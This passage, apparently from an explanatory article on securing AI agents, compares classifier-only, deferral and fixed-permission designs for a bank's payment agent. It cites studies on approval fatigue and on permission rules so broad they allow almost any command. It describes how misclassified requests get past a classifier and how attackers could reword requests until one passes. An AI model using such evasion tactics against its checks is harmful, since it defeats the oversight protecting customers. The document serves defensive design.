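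| Design | Downgrade with a score of 0.80 | Downgrade with a score of 0.998 | Extra work for honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label alone | Sends $5,000 | Sends $5,000 | Only after a false alarm |
| Label plus deferral | Asks staff, who may stop it | Sends $5,000 | Also when the score is low |
| Label within fixed permissions | Requires confirmation by phone | Requires confirmation by phone | Also for every new payee or larger payment |

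Deferral helps with low-confidence downgrades but does not stop high-confidence misses. The base-rate example had 50 misses in a million requests. If all 50 were transfers like this one, each from a different customer's account, and the label alone were enough to authorise them, the bank's customers would lose $250,000. If 10 of the misses had scores below 0.95 and staff stopped all of those, customers would still lose $200,000.

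With fixed permissions, none of the 50 transfers would go through without confirmation by phone. The intruders could still send up to $200 a day from each account to its existing payees, or $10,000 in total on the first day. Rewording their requests wouldn't get them past that limit, whereas with either of the other designs they could find a wording that works and resend it until the account was empty.

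The classifier still has a role in the third design, because its label can add a check or block a payment. Let $P$ be the actions that the fixed permissions allow and $L$ the actions that the label allows. The agent may take only the actions in both sets:

$$A = P \cap L$$

A downgrade can enlarge $L$, but it can't add anything to $P$. A false alarm can still shrink $L$ and block an honest customer.

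This protection fails if $P$ is too large or out of date. In the earlier example, if the bank's records still list an accountant whose permission the customer withdrew last month, the agent may send the account summary. The protection also does not help a customer whom a fraudster has persuaded to confirm a payment, since the request, the payee and the confirmation are all valid.

### What rules can't foresee and people don't notice

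Nobody can write fixed permissions for every request in advance. If the system asks a person about every request the permissions don't cover, that person may stop reading the prompts.

Anthropic tested this in a study of 1,053 paid testers, published in August 2026. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

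Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the classifier would have blocked. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large. If the bank's staff were as inattentive as the testers, they would stop only one or two of the 10 deferred transfers, and the expected loss would be about $243,000 instead of $200,000.

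Anthropic also reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because if 99% of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented. They may pay more attention to a few important questions than to many small ones, or the plans may be wrong more often than the commands are.

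Frequent prompts can also lead people to weaken the rules. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

Anthropic combines fixed rules with a classifier. The agent can read files and edit a project without a classifier check, and the system suspends very broad permissions that users have granted. The classifier judges most other actions. It should never approve some categories of action, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks. However, it has to recognise that an action belongs to such a category, so this doesn't provide the same guarantee as a payment system that rejects unconfirmed payees. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

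Tallam and Miller suggest basing confirmation on what an action can do. An agent could read public or openly shared data after a basic check. Changes within the user's own environment would need a quick confirmation if they relied on untrusted data. Irreversible or externally visible actions would always need full checks and stronger proof of the user's identity. They haven't tested this with CaMeL. A bank, for example, could let the agent look up published fees freely and fill in a transfer form after a quick confirmation, but sending the money would require the customer's phone.

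The same division gives the bank a default for requests that no rule covers. The label could be enough to authorise the agent to draft a document or look up public information, where a mistake is easy to undo. For a payment that no rule covers, the agent would have to wait for explicit permission. Staff and customers would then see fewer permission prompts, and if Anthropic's results carry over to banking, they would be more likely to notice the dangerous ones.
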